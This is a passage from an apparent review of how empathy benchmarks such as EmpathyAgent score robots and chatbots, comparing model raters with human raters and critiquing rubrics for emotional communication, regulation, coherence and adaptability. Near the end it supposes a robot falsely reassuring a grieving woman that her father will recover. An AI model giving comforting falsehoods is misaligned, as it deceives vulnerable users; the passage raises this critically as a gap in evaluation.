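The closest match to emotion regulation is Chi and colleagues' soothing, for which the two models reached kappas of 0.67 and 0.72. But soothing includes validation and praise as well as efforts to calm the user, so a model could do well by recognising validation while missing attempts to calm someone down. Badawi and colleagues define helpfulness as the capacity to reduce the user's distress and improve their emotional state, which is close to what EmpathyAgent means by emotion regulation. Its ICC for consistency was between 0.73 and 0.90, again for the averages of nine chatbots.

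Coherence has two partial matches. One is "consistency", one of seven criteria that *EmplifAI* (2026) used to compare Gemini 2.5 Flash with crowd workers on Japanese medical dialogues. The two sets of scores correlated moderately or strongly for most of the chatbots that wrote the dialogues. The exception was a GPT model. Gemini gave it perfect or nearly perfect scores, which can't help its developers improve it, while the crowd gave it an average of 4.46 out of 5 for consistency and 4.03 for general empathy.

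*Establishing the behavioral feasibility of a structured story-generation paradigm for neurophysiological research* reports how well language models and people agreed when rating short stories for coherence. The ICC was 0.41, lower than for originality or elaboration. Judging whether the parts of a story fit together is a different task from judging whether a robot's actions fit its words, so this result is at most a reason not to assume that coherence is easy to score.

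None of these studies measures anything close to adaptability. To judge it, a rater has to know how the agent would have treated someone else or how it changed during a conversation, but most of the studies show the rater only one reply or one short exchange.

The last table lists the closest evidence for each dimension of EmpathyAgent that depends on a rater's judgement. It leaves out the benchmark's own average of 0.75, which can't be broken down by dimension.

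| EmpathyAgent dimension | Closest quality checked | Model rater | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional communication | Emotional reactions | Gemini 2.5 Pro; GPT-4o-mini | Kappa 0.64; ICC 0.60 |
| Action and dialogue association | Interpretations | Gemini 2.5 Pro; GPT-4o-mini | Kappa 0.59; ICC 0.75 |
| Emotion regulation | Soothing | Qwen3.8-Max; Claude Sonnet 5 | Kappa 0.67; 0.72 |
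| Helpfulness | Practical advice | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Kappa 0.74 |
| Coherence | Consistency | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Moderate or strong correlation for most chatbots |
| Individual understanding | No close match | – | – |
| Adaptability | No close match | – | – |

Chen and colleagues found GPT-4o and LLaVA weakest on the two dimensions without a match. There is no published evidence that GPT-4-turbo, which produced the scores, judges either dimension as a person would. None of the other studies here tested GPT-4-turbo, and all of them used text, so the check of 50 samples is the only evidence of agreement about a robot's physical actions. Chen and colleagues' conclusion may still be correct, and EmoHarbor's similar finding about tailoring support to individuals makes it more plausible.

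## Can emotional communication be scored, in words and in a robot's face, voice and movement?

Chen and colleagues use a single score for both recognising the character's emotion and expressing an appropriate one in return. Recognition is easier to test than expression, because a person can say what they felt. A robot's expression may also depend on its face, voice and movements, which a transcript doesn't record.

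### One score for two abilities

Suppose two robots reply to the woman on the stairs. One says, "You are sad because your father did not recognise you. The dishwasher will finish at nine." The other says, "Oh, you poor thing, you must be exhausted! Let's get those shoes off and find you a blanket." The first robot identifies her feeling and its cause but is cold, while the second is warm but mistakes her grief for tiredness. A rater might reasonably give each of them 5 out of 10, so their developers would see the same score even though the robots have opposite faults.

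For plans and actions, Chen and colleagues tell the rater to assess whether the robot "appreciates exactly how the things feel to the character", whether it cares about the character's feelings and whether it "expresses appropriate emotion". They don't say how much each should count, so two raters could follow the instructions and still disagree about the cold robot if one cares more about accuracy and the other about warmth.

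When the task is only to describe the scenario, the instructions leave out expression. GPT-4o scored higher on that version than on the version for actions. Its scores on the other three dimensions that apply to both tasks fell further from description to action, so the action task probably lowered scores in general. The difference is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o recognises emotions better than it expresses them.

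Separate scores would help. *When and How to Express Empathy in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Arzate Cruz, Montiel-Vazquez and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for the tabletop robot Haru that rates EPITOME's emotional reactions and interpretations separately. The cold robot would score well on interpretations and badly on emotional reactions. But the warm robot could score well on both, because the system rates a reply without using the message it answers, so it can detect that the reply names a feeling but not whether the feeling is the right one.

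### Can a rater know "exactly how" something feels?

The phrase "exactly how" comes from RoPE, where users answer questions about their own experiences. An outside rater has only the story, and in some of EmpathyAgent's stories even the basic emotion is unclear.

In one story, a lawyer comes home after a long day in court, examines a rare coin and says, "Ah... a new addition to the collection..." The story doesn't name a feeling. The human annotators preferred a response that offered water, a folder for his coin details and soothing music, and explained that he was tired. But his remark sounds pleased, so a response to his pleasure in the coin would have been just as plausible.

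The librarian's story mentions anxiety, so a rater can judge whether the robot noticed it and whether its response fits. But it isn't clear from the story whether she mostly dreads rejection or is ashamed of hesitating, and because she is invented, there is nothing more to find out. Raters are instructed to judge whether the robot appreciates "exactly how" things feel, but the story doesn't contain enough detail for that.

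### Checking recognition against an answer

Researchers can give a recognition test an answer key either by choosing the emotion in advance or by asking the person.

For *HumDial-EIBench*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 52 speakers act out scripts in Chinese or English, with the emotions chosen in advance. They then tested eight models that take in speech directly, using multiple-choice questions with four options. On questions about how a speaker's emotions changed over three to five turns, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 88% of the time, GPT-4o-audio 83%, and the weakest model, Freeze-Omni, 11%. Guessing would have scored 25%, so Freeze-Omni probably had trouble with the format of the test as well as with the emotions.

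A harder task used single sentences. Speakers said each sentence once in a voice that matched the words and once in a voice that contradicted them, as in sarcasm. One of the wrong options was always a literal reading of the words. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

| Model | Chinese, voice matches words | Chinese, voice contradicts words | English, voice matches words | English, voice contradicts words |
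|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80 | 50 | 70 | 62 |
| Doubao-realtime | 74 | 54 | 64 | 40 |
| Kimi-Audio | 80 | 48 | 80 | 38 |
| GPT-4o-audio | 70 | 34 | 68 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 88 | 22 | 86 | 32 |

All eight models did worse when the voice contradicted the words. Qwen2.5-Omni had the best scores when they matched, but in Chinese it did worse than guessing when they didn't. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models still treat speech largely as a transcript. A robot with this weakness would believe someone who said "I'm fine" in a breaking voice. Each percentage seems to be based on about 50 recordings, so Gemini's small drop in English could be chance, but most of the other drops are too large to be explained that way. Newer models may do better.

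The answer key in such a test records the emotion in the script, which the speaker may not have felt. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) instead asked 123 Americans which emotions their own social media posts expressed. The participants labelled 729 posts, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Six other people and five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then labelled the same posts.

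| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| People of the author's age group, gender and race | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People who differed from the author on at least two of these | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The models found more of the emotions that the writers had marked than other people did, and their labels were wrong about as often. The figures are low partly because there are many categories, so a label of "sadness" counts as a miss if the writer chose "grief". People similar to the writer did at least as well as the models on sadness and grief, which a robot that comforts people will often encounter.

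Li and colleagues' results also suggest caution about testing emotion recognition against crowd workers' labels, as developers often do. If crowd workers misread the emotion in a post, a model that identifies it correctly is marked wrong. Labels from the posts' writers are a better standard but still imperfect, because Li and colleagues asked what the post expressed, and a person may hide a feeling in public.

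### Credit for a feeling the agent misread

Users can report their own emotions, but they are less reliable judges of whether an agent has recognised them. In *Empathetic Conversational Agents* (Saffaryazdi, Gunasekaran and colleagues, 2025), 23 people talked to an animated woman on a screen about emotional photographs. In one version, her answers were neutral and her face stayed neutral while they spoke. In the other, software estimated each person's emotion from brain activity, skin conductance and pulse. Her face mirrored the estimate, updating every five seconds, and her answers were chosen to suit it.

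The estimates were poor. They matched participants' own reports 69.1% of the time on whether they were calm or excited, but only 57.3% of the time on whether they felt good or bad. Guessing would be right about half the time if the reports were evenly split. Yet participants rated the mirroring version significantly higher for empathy and for identifying their feelings.

The sympathetic answers may explain part of this, since the versions differed in words as well as faces. Still, the result suggests people credit an agent with understanding when it visibly reacts, even if it often reacts to the wrong thing. The warm robot on the stairs might get credit for the same reason. A user's rating of "it knew how I felt" is therefore evidence about perceived empathy, and developers need to check separately whether the agent was right.

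### Why expression has no answer key

The woman on the stairs could tell a researcher that she felt grief. But if asked which expression the robot should have shown, she might say that several would have been fine, or that she hadn't thought about it. A concerned face, a lowered voice and a silent nod could all suit the same moment.

Participants in Saffaryazdi and colleagues' study rated the mirroring version significantly higher for showing an appropriate emotion and showing it at the right time. The two versions did not differ significantly on whether she "displayed the best expression for the situation". People can recognise that an expression fits without thinking it is the best one available.

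An evaluator can't treat copying the user's emotion as the right answer either, because mirroring sadness can look like sympathy but mirroring anger could make an argument worse. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (Lim and Yalçin, 2026) reviews an experiment with MAX, an animated character that played a game against people. Players found it odd when MAX cheered their victories, because it was supposed to be their opponent. A version of MAX that showed no emotion irritated them even more, and a calming gesture from MAX reduced their negative feelings when they were frustrated. EmpathyAgent's one example of appropriate emotion is a robot that "seems to feel bad" when the character is sad or disappointed, which covers few of these situations.

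Without an answer key, researchers depend on raters. In another part of *HumDial-EIBench*, models gave spoken replies to an emotional speaker. Two language models scored the words from 1 to 5, and ten experienced listeners scored the voice. In Chinese, Doubao-realtime had the most empathic voice, at 3.79, but the two judges gave its words 3.24 and 3.29. GPT-4o-audio had the highest scores for words, at least 3.77 from each judge, so a developer who had only the transcripts would have picked it, even though listeners gave its voice the lowest score, 3.23.

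The scores themselves have problems. The two language models' scores for one system's words differed by a full point. The listeners also rated how clear and natural each voice was, and this rating was within 0.13 points of the vocal empathy rating for every system in both languages. Natural voices may really be more empathic, but the listeners may also have been judging sound quality in both ratings.

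### What a transcript leaves out

Two robots could offer the woman company or quiet in the same words, and their transcripts would be identical. But one might stop, turn towards her and wait a moment before speaking softly, while the other might interrupt her in a bright voice as it rolls past with the laundry.

Before language models, robots could say very little, so designers relied on other ways to communicate. Lim and Yalçin describe Kismet, an early robot that had no language and showed emotion through its posture, face and tone of voice. The Sensitive Artificial Listener responded to people with facial and spoken feedback. Users preferred the full system to a version with an expressionless voice and face, and found the full system more engaging and appropriate.

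In a study of an animated agent called M-Path, facial expressions alone conveyed affective empathy, and adding words did not significantly increase it. Lim and Yalçin conclude that "how you say it" matters as well as what you say. This is one study of one agent, but if the finding is general, a transcript can leave out most of the warmth an agent conveys.

Nods and brief sounds such as "uh huh" have a further function. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan ranked the ways in which listeners show that they have understood, from weakest to strongest:

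1. They keep paying attention.
2. They make a relevant next contribution.
3. They acknowledge what they heard, with a nod or an "uh huh".
4. They demonstrate what they understood, for example by rephrasing it.
5. They repeat some or all of it word for word.

A transcript captures rephrasing and repetition well, but it leaves out attentive silence and nods. *Empathic Grounding* (Arjmand, Nouraei and colleagues, 2024) places a brief look of concern between acknowledgement and demonstration. The look shows that the listener has understood whether the news is good or bad, without interrupting the speaker.

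Timing is another problem, because a robot has to read someone's behaviour before it can react. *Breaking the 15% Barrier*, a 2026 study of a robot that responds to people's nonverbal behaviour, allowed the robot one second to react. Gemini 3.5 Flash took an average of 6.6 seconds to describe the behaviour in a two-second video, and a lighter version took 2.5 seconds. A sympathetic look that arrives six seconds late may seem like a response to the person's next sentence, which might not call for sympathy.

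EmpathyAgent does not measure emotional communication through face, voice or expressive movement, because its robot can't make facial expressions, gestures, nods or glances, and its speech is only text. The rater can consider only the robot's words and the errands it runs.

### A robot that asks about pain

Arjmand and colleagues tested whether a robot's reactions affect how empathic people find it. They used Furhat, a robot head with an animated face projected onto it, to interview people about pain they had felt in the past two weeks. A researcher in another room chose when the robot moved to the next question, so misunderstandings wouldn't derail the interview. Only the robot's reactions to the answers were automatic, and there were two versions:

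- The neutral robot kept a neutral face, nodded at random and said things like "Noted" or "OK".
- The empathic robot used software to read the person's facial expression. GPT-3.5 then combined this with the person's words and chose a facial expression, a nod or no nod, and a short sympathetic remark.

Eighteen people completed the experiment, but a technical error ruled out one person's data, leaving eight in the neutral group and nine in the empathic group. The empathic robot scored significantly higher on questionnaires about empathic listening, emotional intelligence and the bond between user and robot. On a seven-point scale, the empathic group rated how well they and the robot understood each other at 4.78 on average, compared with 3.13 in the neutral group. The empathic group also gave higher ratings for how much the robot cared about them, at 5.00 against 3.50, but with so few people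 that difference could easily be due to chance.

The effects look large but are very uncertain. The difference in empathic listening was about one standard deviation, with a 95% interval from almost zero to about two. Arjmand and colleagues also tested at least a dozen outcomes, which raises the odds that one or two of the positive results are flukes. The interviews were consistent with the questionnaires. All nine people in the empathic group said that the robot had listened to them, compared with three of the eight in the neutral group. One of the other five said that it had listened, then clarified that they meant it had recorded them.

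The experiment can't show how much the robot's face contributed, because the empathic robot also said kinder and more specific things. Interruptions may also have affected the results. The robot treated a pause as the end of an answer, and six of the eight people in the neutral group complained that it interrupted them, compared with four of the nine in the empathic group. The setup was the same for both groups, so people may have forgiven interruptions more readily when the robot expressed sympathy.

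It is also unclear whether the empathic robot recognised emotions correctly. One participant smiled while confirming a recent painful experience. GPT-3.5 interpreted the smile as a sign of resilience, and the robot said, "I appreciate your honesty and strength." Without the smile as input, the robot would have looked concerned and said that it understood the person's pain. Arjmand and colleagues present the response based on the smile as more accurate, but people also smile out of politeness or embarrassment, and they don't report asking this participant what the smile meant.

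Researchers can separate the effects of words and movements by keeping the words the same and changing only the movements. *Real-time Generation of Various Types of Nodding for Avatar Attentive Listening System* (2025) describes a similar design, in which an on-screen listener responds to the same recordings with short spoken acknowledgements, nods or both, and people rate how well it seems to listen. Repeating the pain interview with both robots making the same remarks would show what the face adds.

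### Does a physical body help?

*Exploring the Effect of Robotic Embodiment and Empathetic Tone of LLMs* (Darwesh, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared Pepper, a humanoid robot, with a voice chatbot on a laptop. GPT-4o generated the words for both, with instructions to be either empathetic or neutral. Sixty people took part, 15 for each combination of agent and tone. They read about Katie Banks, a fictional young woman in financial trouble, and discussed with one of the agents whether they would volunteer to help her.

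| Average score for perceived empathy | Pepper | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Empathetic instructions | 25.3 | 24.1 |
| Neutral instructions | 25.7 | 24.8 |

None of the differences was significant, but this is weak evidence that bodies don't matter. The empathetic instructions did not raise perceived empathy either, which suggests that participants barely noticed the difference between the two tones. If the agents expressed little empathy, a body would not have added much to it. The participants were also discussing a stranger's troubles, so neither agent had to comfort anyone. The groups were small too, which makes modest effects hard to detect, as Darwesh and colleagues acknowledge.

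Arjmand and colleagues changed how the robot reacted to each answer, while Darwesh and colleagues changed the machine and the general tone of its words. Their results are compatible, since a robot's behaviour may matter much more than whether it is physically present.

### Can models rate a voice?

Models can now take in sound and video, so they could in principle rate these channels directly. The best evidence concerns voices. In *AEQ-Bench* (Luo, Yao and colleagues, 2026), models and people rated how supportive a spoken reply sounded (good, fair or poor), considering its tone, pace and pauses. GPT-4o-audio agreed with the human raters 88.7% of the time, slightly more than two humans agreed with each other (86.5%). Qwen2.5-Omni reached 80.3% and the older Qwen2-Audio 66.3%.

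These figures overstate agreement because the definition was lenient. Luo and colleagues compared how raters ranked pairs of replies, and they counted it as agreement when one rater preferred a reply by a single grade and the other called the pair a tie. Under this rule, a model that assigned the three grades at random would agree with randomly scoring humans about 65% of the time. Qwen2-Audio may therefore have done little better than guessing, while GPT-4o-audio probably detected something relevant in the audio.

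When Luo and colleagues switched to a five-point scale, agreement between model raters and people fell to 43%. If they kept the same rule for counting agreement, random scores would agree about half the time. The model raters ranked the systems in roughly the same overall order as people did, but differed on the best ones. People preferred the voices of the Qwen-Omni systems to GPT's, while the model raters rated GPT's higher.

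*EchoMind*, a 2025 benchmark for speech models, points to a similar disagreement. People gave GPT-4o-Audio notably lower scores for vocal empathy than the automatic scoring did. They said its voice was more formal than the softer, warmer voices of other systems.

Giving the rater a written description of the voice doesn't solve the problem. Luo and colleagues had a model caption the recordings, and the captions tended to be too favorable, describing flat voices as calm, gentle and empathetic. When they asked for objective captions, the ratings came closer to people's but tended to be too harsh. When they asked models which emotion a voice conveyed, the models also relied mainly on the words. Wang and colleagues used human listeners for the voices in *HumDial-EIBench* because they considered automated tools unreliable for this.

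### Can models rate a face or a gesture?

No published study appears to have compared a model's ratings of empathy in a robot's face, gaze or gestures with people's ratings. The nearest evidence, from other tasks, is not encouraging.

In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies*, Shrestha, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave models the profiles of 673 people and asked the models to predict how those people would rate videos for emotional arousal, drama and novelty. The predictions of Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3 Omni agreed with the real ratings only to a limited extent. They were too low on average and too close to the middle of the scale. Predicting one viewer's reaction is harder than judging whether an expression is suitable, so a model might do better at rating a robot's expressions.

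Gaze seems especially difficult to score. In *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction*, a 2025 study, an expert checked a model's interpretations of how people behaved near a robot. The interpretations were right for 14 of 17 clips that depended on how close people came, but for only 65 of 108 that depended on where they looked. A model that often misreads a person's gaze may also misread a robot's, although a robot's eyes are usually simpler.

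Human ratings of movement also depend on appearance. *Reality Check*, a 2026 study of animated gestures, tested seven styles of avatar in three experiments and found that the avatar's appearance and the way its face was shown systematically changed how people judged the gestures. A model rater that matched people's scores for one robot might therefore fail to match them for another with a different face, even if the two moved identically.

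More specific rubrics could make the task easier. *UUBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that converse through sound and video, gives separate scores for whether an avatar's expression, gaze and posture suit the social context and whether they look human. For example, an avatar that should look restrained loses points for a short burst of emphatic eyebrow raises, which a rater can find in a recording. But the rater must first know what the other person feels to judge whether restraint is the right choice.

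## Can emotion regulation be scored, and whose emotion is being regulated?

People regulate their own emotions when they count to ten before answering an insult, and they regulate someone else's when they talk a frightened friend through a few slow breaths. Yalçın mainly used "emotion regulation" for the agent's own emotions, while EmpathyAgent uses it for the character's. A robot can be good at one and bad at the other, so a score means little unless it is clear whose emotion the rater had in mind.

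### From the robot's temper to the character's mood

A robot can have an emotional response in the engineering sense even if it has no feelings to control. For example, a robot whose software copies the user's expression would scowl and raise its voice if the woman on the stairs shouted at it. Regulation in Yalçın's sense would tone that response down, or strengthen it if the context called for more warmth. An evaluator could test this by having people insult the robot and checking whether its replies stay calm. Deng and colleagues come close to such a test with simulated users who become increasingly hostile.

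In Yalçın's account, the relevant personality and mood are those of whoever is regulating the emotion. Chen and colleagues' rubric uses the character's personality and mood instead. The rater identifies the character's emotion, checks whether the robot tries to regulate it through words or actions, and judges whether it does so appropriately "based on personality and mood of the character". The rubric's examples of success are the comfort, encouragement and praise from RoPE.

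Chen and colleagues' usage is legitimate, since psychologists also study how people regulate each other's emotions. Most owners of a household robot would probably care more about their own mood than the robot's. But this usage leaves the ability Yalçın described, regulating one's own emotions, almost unscored. EmpathyAgent checks the robot's own emotion only under emotional communication, where the score depends partly on whether the robot expresses an appropriate emotion.

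### Five points at which a robot could help

In 1998 the psychologist James Gross described five points at which people can influence an emotion, from before it starts to after it has taken hold. *LifeSide* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI companions, bases its regulation score largely on this model. The examples in the table are invented.

| Stage in Gross's model | What it involves | What the robot could do for the woman on the stairs |
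|---|---|---|
| Situation selection | Choosing which situations to enter or avoid | Offer to ask her sister to come on the next visit |
| Situation modification | Changing the situation itself | Turn off the noisy dishwasher |
| Attentional deployment | Directing attention towards or away from something | Put on a radio programme she likes |
| Cognitive change, or reappraisal | Changing what the situation means | Say that her father's illness, not indifference, made him forget |
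| Response modulation | Acting on the emotion once it is there | Offer to do some slow breathing with her |

EmpathyAgent's rubric doesn't distinguish between these stages, but its human annotators seem to have favoured relaxation and distraction. They mentioned one or both when explaining four of their five choices. In one example, a nurse comes home from a long shift and has to clean up after her children. In one response, the robot brings water and turns on the television. In the other, it fetches toilet paper and says, "Let me take care of this for you." The annotators preferred the television because they thought she needed to relax or be distracted, but many tired parents would rather have had help with the mess.

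In 2015, Gross extended the model so that a person first decides whether the emotion needs regulating at all, then selects a strategy and carries it out. *ER-EDF* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds these steps into a system for voice assistants. The system recognises the speaker's emotion, uses a fixed rule to pick a goal such as calming or validating, and gives that goal to a language model, which writes the reply. If the speaker sounds neutral, the system doesn't try to change anything.

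Raters using EmpathyAgent's rubric look for an attempt at regulation whatever the character feels, so a robot that sensibly leaves a contented person alone earns no points for regulation.

### Is a stock phrase enough?

In EmpathyAgent's action task, GPT-4o scored higher on emotion regulation (8.43) than on any other dimension that depends on a rater's judgement, including emotional communication (6.69) and individual understanding (5.69). This is odd, because a robot should need to understand someone's mood and personality to regulate their emotions in a way that suits both.

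One explanation is that comfort often works without much understanding. A hot drink is welcome whether someone is tired, sad or worried. Another is that raters give credit for the attempt, since almost any offer to help someone relax resembles the rubric's examples of success. Raters may also be more generous on some questions than on others. The averages can't separate these explanations.

The instructions given to the tested models make it more plausible that the score credits the attempt. Their example of a correct answer has a robot bring water, turn on the television and say, "You've had a long day. Why don't you take a moment to unwind?" A model could reuse this for most characters with small changes. The adaptability rubric penalises habitually bringing water and turning on the radio, but that lowers the adaptability score rather than the emotion regulation score.

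A simple check would be to give every character the same response, such as switching on the radio and offering soothing music, and score it. If that response averaged 8 for regulation, the regulation score would measure little more than whether the robot had said something comforting. Chen and colleagues did not report such a baseline.

Other evaluators judge stock phrases more harshly. The naturalness rubric in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) includes an example of a poor reply to someone exhausted by work, which begins, "I completely understand how you feel."

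Automatic measures can be easier to satisfy. Jin and colleagues' Empathy-Concern Index uses a list that gives each word one score for concern about others and another for personal distress. For a reply of $N$ words, the basic index is

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\text{concern}_i - \text{distress}_i\right)$$

and words that are not on the list count as zero. A full version deducts points for repetition, excessive length and poor fit with the conversation. It should catch a robot that says "I'm so sorry" five times, but one smooth cliché could still do well.

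The index also measures concern, although the system is meant to regulate emotion. Jin and colleagues used human preferences and similarity to reference replies as well, and found that the system improved empathetic responses across five audio models. None of these measures could show that a speaker calmed down, because the speakers came from existing recordings, some from the sitcom *Friends*, and never heard the replies.

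### Separating regulation from empathy and choice

LifeSide uses invented users whose conversations span two to three years of their lives. A language model plays the user, generating first a hidden thought and then a remark that reveals only part of it, as when a person might say "I'm fine" while dreading an exam. The companion receives only the remark. A judge model receives both the remark and the hidden thought, and scores the companion's support from 0 to 5 on six dimensions.

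The table compares GPT-5-mini working from the full conversation history with seven versions of it that retrieved up to eight records from that history.

| LifeSide dimension | What the judge looks for | Full history | With retrieval or memory systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | Recognising and validating the user's distress | 2.00 | 1.56–1.85 |
| Cause recall | Connecting the distress to earlier events | 0.85 | 0.97–1.08 |
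| Personal alignment | Fitting the support to this user | 1.78 | 1.62–1.86 |
| Regulation | Helping the user reach a more manageable state | 1.52 | 0.85–0.97 |
| Autonomy support | Leaving choices to the user | 2.02 | 1.97–2.26 |
| Collaboration | Working out the next step together | 2.02 | 1.98–2.26 |

For emotion regulation, a companion scores 0 if it makes the distress worse and 2 if it gives shallow advice or rushes to a solution. Basic coping support scores 3. A 5 requires strong support through grounding (bringing attention back to the present), reappraisal and realistic next steps. "Let me put on some soothing music" would probably score a 2 or a 3.

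Separate scores for empathy, regulation and autonomy support help because a response can calm someone while treating them badly. If the robot ordered the woman on the stairs to stop crying and breathe in for four seconds, the breathing might help, but she would have no say. The order should lose points for autonomy support even if it gains some for regulation. Saying "That must have hurt" shows empathy but may do little to calm her.

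The results suggest that the judge can distinguish regulation from some of the other dimensions. All seven retrieval and memory systems raised cause recall and lowered regulation, and six raised autonomy support. Wu and colleagues attribute the lower regulation scores to companions that retrieve isolated facts without using them to meet the user's present needs. A companion might mention last year's failed exam without helping with this year's. By contrast, the averages for autonomy support and collaboration never differed by more than 0.01, so the judge may have scored those two as one quality.

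GPT-5-mini scored 1.52 out of 5 in LifeSide and GPT-4o scored 8.43 out of 10 in EmpathyAgent, but the models, scales and judges differ, so the scores do not show that GPT-5-mini is worse at comforting people. LifeSide is also a harder test, because its users hide some of their distress, whereas EmpathyAgent tells the model to be empathic. GPT-5-mini recognised that LifeSide's users needed support only 42.4% of the time. LifeSide does not measure any real person's feelings, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their judge lacks a human counsellor's clinical nuance.

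### Did anyone feel better?

Raters can judge from a transcript whether an agent tried to help and whether the attempt was sensible. They can't see whether it worked.

In *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress*, Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues (2026) had 100 employees of a large American technology company discuss a stressful situation at work with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot worked through 11 questions, and the conversation took 23 minutes on average. Before and after the conversation, participants answered the same questionnaires about how they felt.

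| Measure | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress about the situation (1–5) | 3.38 | 3.09 | 0.002 |
| Seeing stress as useful (eight statements combined) | 20.71 | 22.41 | 0.002 |
| How demanding the situation felt (1–5) | 3.40 | 3.28 | 0.17 |
| Feeling able to cope (1–5) | 2.97 | 3.14 | 0.07 |

Average stress fell by 0.29 points, which is modest, and most people's ratings probably didn't change at all. This follows from the published statistics. The effect size for this kind of test is

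$$r = 1 - \frac{4W}{n(n+1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of people whose rating changed and $W$ is the test statistic. With $W = 216$ and $r = 0.54$, $n$ is about 43. So if the test dropped unchanged ratings, as it usually does, about 57 of the 100 participants gave the same stress rating before and after.

The study had no control group, so the chatbot may not have caused the improvement. One participant compared the activity to journaling, and writing about a problem may help by itself. The results also leave out people who gave up partway through. A better test would give half the participants the same 11 questions on a plain form.

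Bhattacharjee and colleagues also used two text classifiers and a language model to analyse what participants wrote. All three showed a fall in negative sentiment or stress between the first and last thirds of the conversation. This matches the questionnaire results, but the order of the questions in the conversation could have produced it. The early questions ask for the most troubling part of the situation and the most troubling thought, while the later ones ask how to see challenges as opportunities. Anyone who answered as asked would sound more cheerful by the end, even if they felt no better.

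The chatbot acknowledged what people said and asked questions until they found a new way to see the situation themselves, rather than offering its own reappraisals. A rater looking for comfort, encouragement and praise might therefore have given it a lower score than a robot that brings water and turns on the radio, even if its questions did more good. Some participants appreciated the validation, but one wrote, "It might have been better if it had challenged me."

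The same paper describes work by Zhan and colleagues in which clinical psychologists judged that reappraisals written by guided language models followed established principles more closely than human-written ones did. That is good evidence about the quality of the reappraisals, but it can't replace before-and-after ratings from the people whose emotions are being regulated.

### A robot for parents and children

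Parents often help children calm down, which is harder when the parents are upset themselves. In *Facilitating Co-regulation*, Li, Schijve and colleagues (2026) tested a robot that tries to support both. The robot was MiRo-E, which is small and rabbit-like, with movable ears and coloured lights, and GPT-4o supplied its words. It asked parent and child to describe something that had recently upset them, explained how to deal with such feelings, led an exercise such as deep breathing, and reviewed what they had learned. A human operator could pause the robot or block an unsuitable reply.

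Six parent-child pairs took part, with children aged 6 to 12. The operator never had to block a reply. In interviews, parents valued suggestions that fitted their situation, such as ways of validating a child's stress about moving school. However, the families came from the researchers' personal networks. The interviews were about engagement and trust, and Li and colleagues did not measure whether anyone became calmer. They plan to do so in a larger study in which parents and children work together on frustrating tasks.

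Sometimes the children looked after the robot. It could act sad by lowering its gaze, backing away and sighing, and children often responded by petting it. The researchers welcomed this as a sign of empathy. Caring for the robot may be good practice for a calm child, but a distressed child might not need to comfort a robot too. EmpathyAgent's rubric wouldn't capture this difference, because it scores only what the robot does for the character.

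The robot also had trouble identifying who was speaking. GPT-4o had to infer the speaker from context, and when parent and child talked at once, the system merged their words. It could therefore try to soothe the child in response to something the parent had said. Scoring emotion regulation in a family should include checking that the robot is responding to the right person.

### When soothing is the wrong aim

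Suppose the woman on the stairs is furious because the ward gave her father another patient's tablets. Jin and colleagues' rule assigns anger and other intense negative emotions the goal "de-escalate". It uses only how unpleasant and how intense the emotion is, so the reason for her anger doesn't affect the goal. Calming her may help her explain what happened, but she also needs to report the mistake. Under LifeSide's rubric, a robot could score well for helping her write to the hospital, since that is a realistic next step. EmpathyAgent's rubric covers whether the response suits her personality and mood, but not whether her anger is justified.

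Measuring a user's feelings wouldn't show whether the problem behind them had been solved. In Bhattacharjee et al.'s study, one participant first felt unsupported by coworkers and later wondered whether burnout explained the anger. That may have been a real insight. But if the coworkers were at fault, a lower stress rating would count as a success even though the problem remained.

Grief causes a different difficulty. If her father no longer recognises her, there may be nothing to fix, and she may not want to stop feeling sad about it. Jin and colleagues' rule suits this case well because it calls for validating sadness without trying to cheer the person up. LifeSide penalises rushing to solutions, but its description of a top score for regulation includes reappraisal and next steps, so a companion that just kept her company might not get full marks. A questionnaire that measured only sadness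 could miss the benefit entirely. Asking whether she felt less alone would be better.

A user who wants to be left alone is even harder for EmpathyAgent to handle. A robot can choose to take no action, but the instructions require it to speak, so one that quietly left the room would break the rules even if silence was the kindest response. The benchmark also dropped the RoPE item about knowing when the user wants to talk. LifeSide's autonomy dimension comes closer to what is needed because it gives credit for letting the user refuse help. A scenario could test this directly by having the character ask for quiet and deducting points for every further attempt at comfort.

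False reassurance can satisfy both kinds of measurement. Suppose the doctors have said her father's memory will not recover, but she tells the robot he was only tired and will know her tomorrow. If it replies, "Of course he will," it has comforted and encouraged her, and she may honestly report feeling better. None of LifeSide's six dimensions directly measures whether the reassurance is true. Chi and colleagues' score for endorsing would help, because it records when an agent agrees with the user's version of events, but a rater would also need to know what the doctors had said. Asking her again after the next day's visit might reveal harm that a questionnaire right after the conversation would miss.

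## Can adaptability and coherence be scored?

Adaptability means responding differently when the person or situation is different, for example by not comforting someone who wants to be left alone. Coherence means that an agent's words, actions and successive responses fit together. In EmpathyAgent, the model rater scores both after reading a single response, which is enough to judge part of coherence but not adaptability.

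### Why one response can't show adaptation

Chen and colleagues tell the rater to look for rigid behaviour, such as a robot that "acts just the same" whatever the character reveals, or one that "frequently exhibits fixed actions" like fetching water. Both examples describe a pattern across several cases, but the rater sees only one response to one character. If the robot brings the librarian a glass of water, the rater can't know whether it would have brought one to the lawyer too. The wording comes from RoPE, where it makes more sense because a user who has spent time with a robot can compare several of its responses.

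The rater therefore has to guess at adaptability from how generic the response looks. A robot that always offers quiet will seem sensitive in a scenario about someone who wants quiet, while one that fetches water because the character has just come back from a run may seem mechanical.

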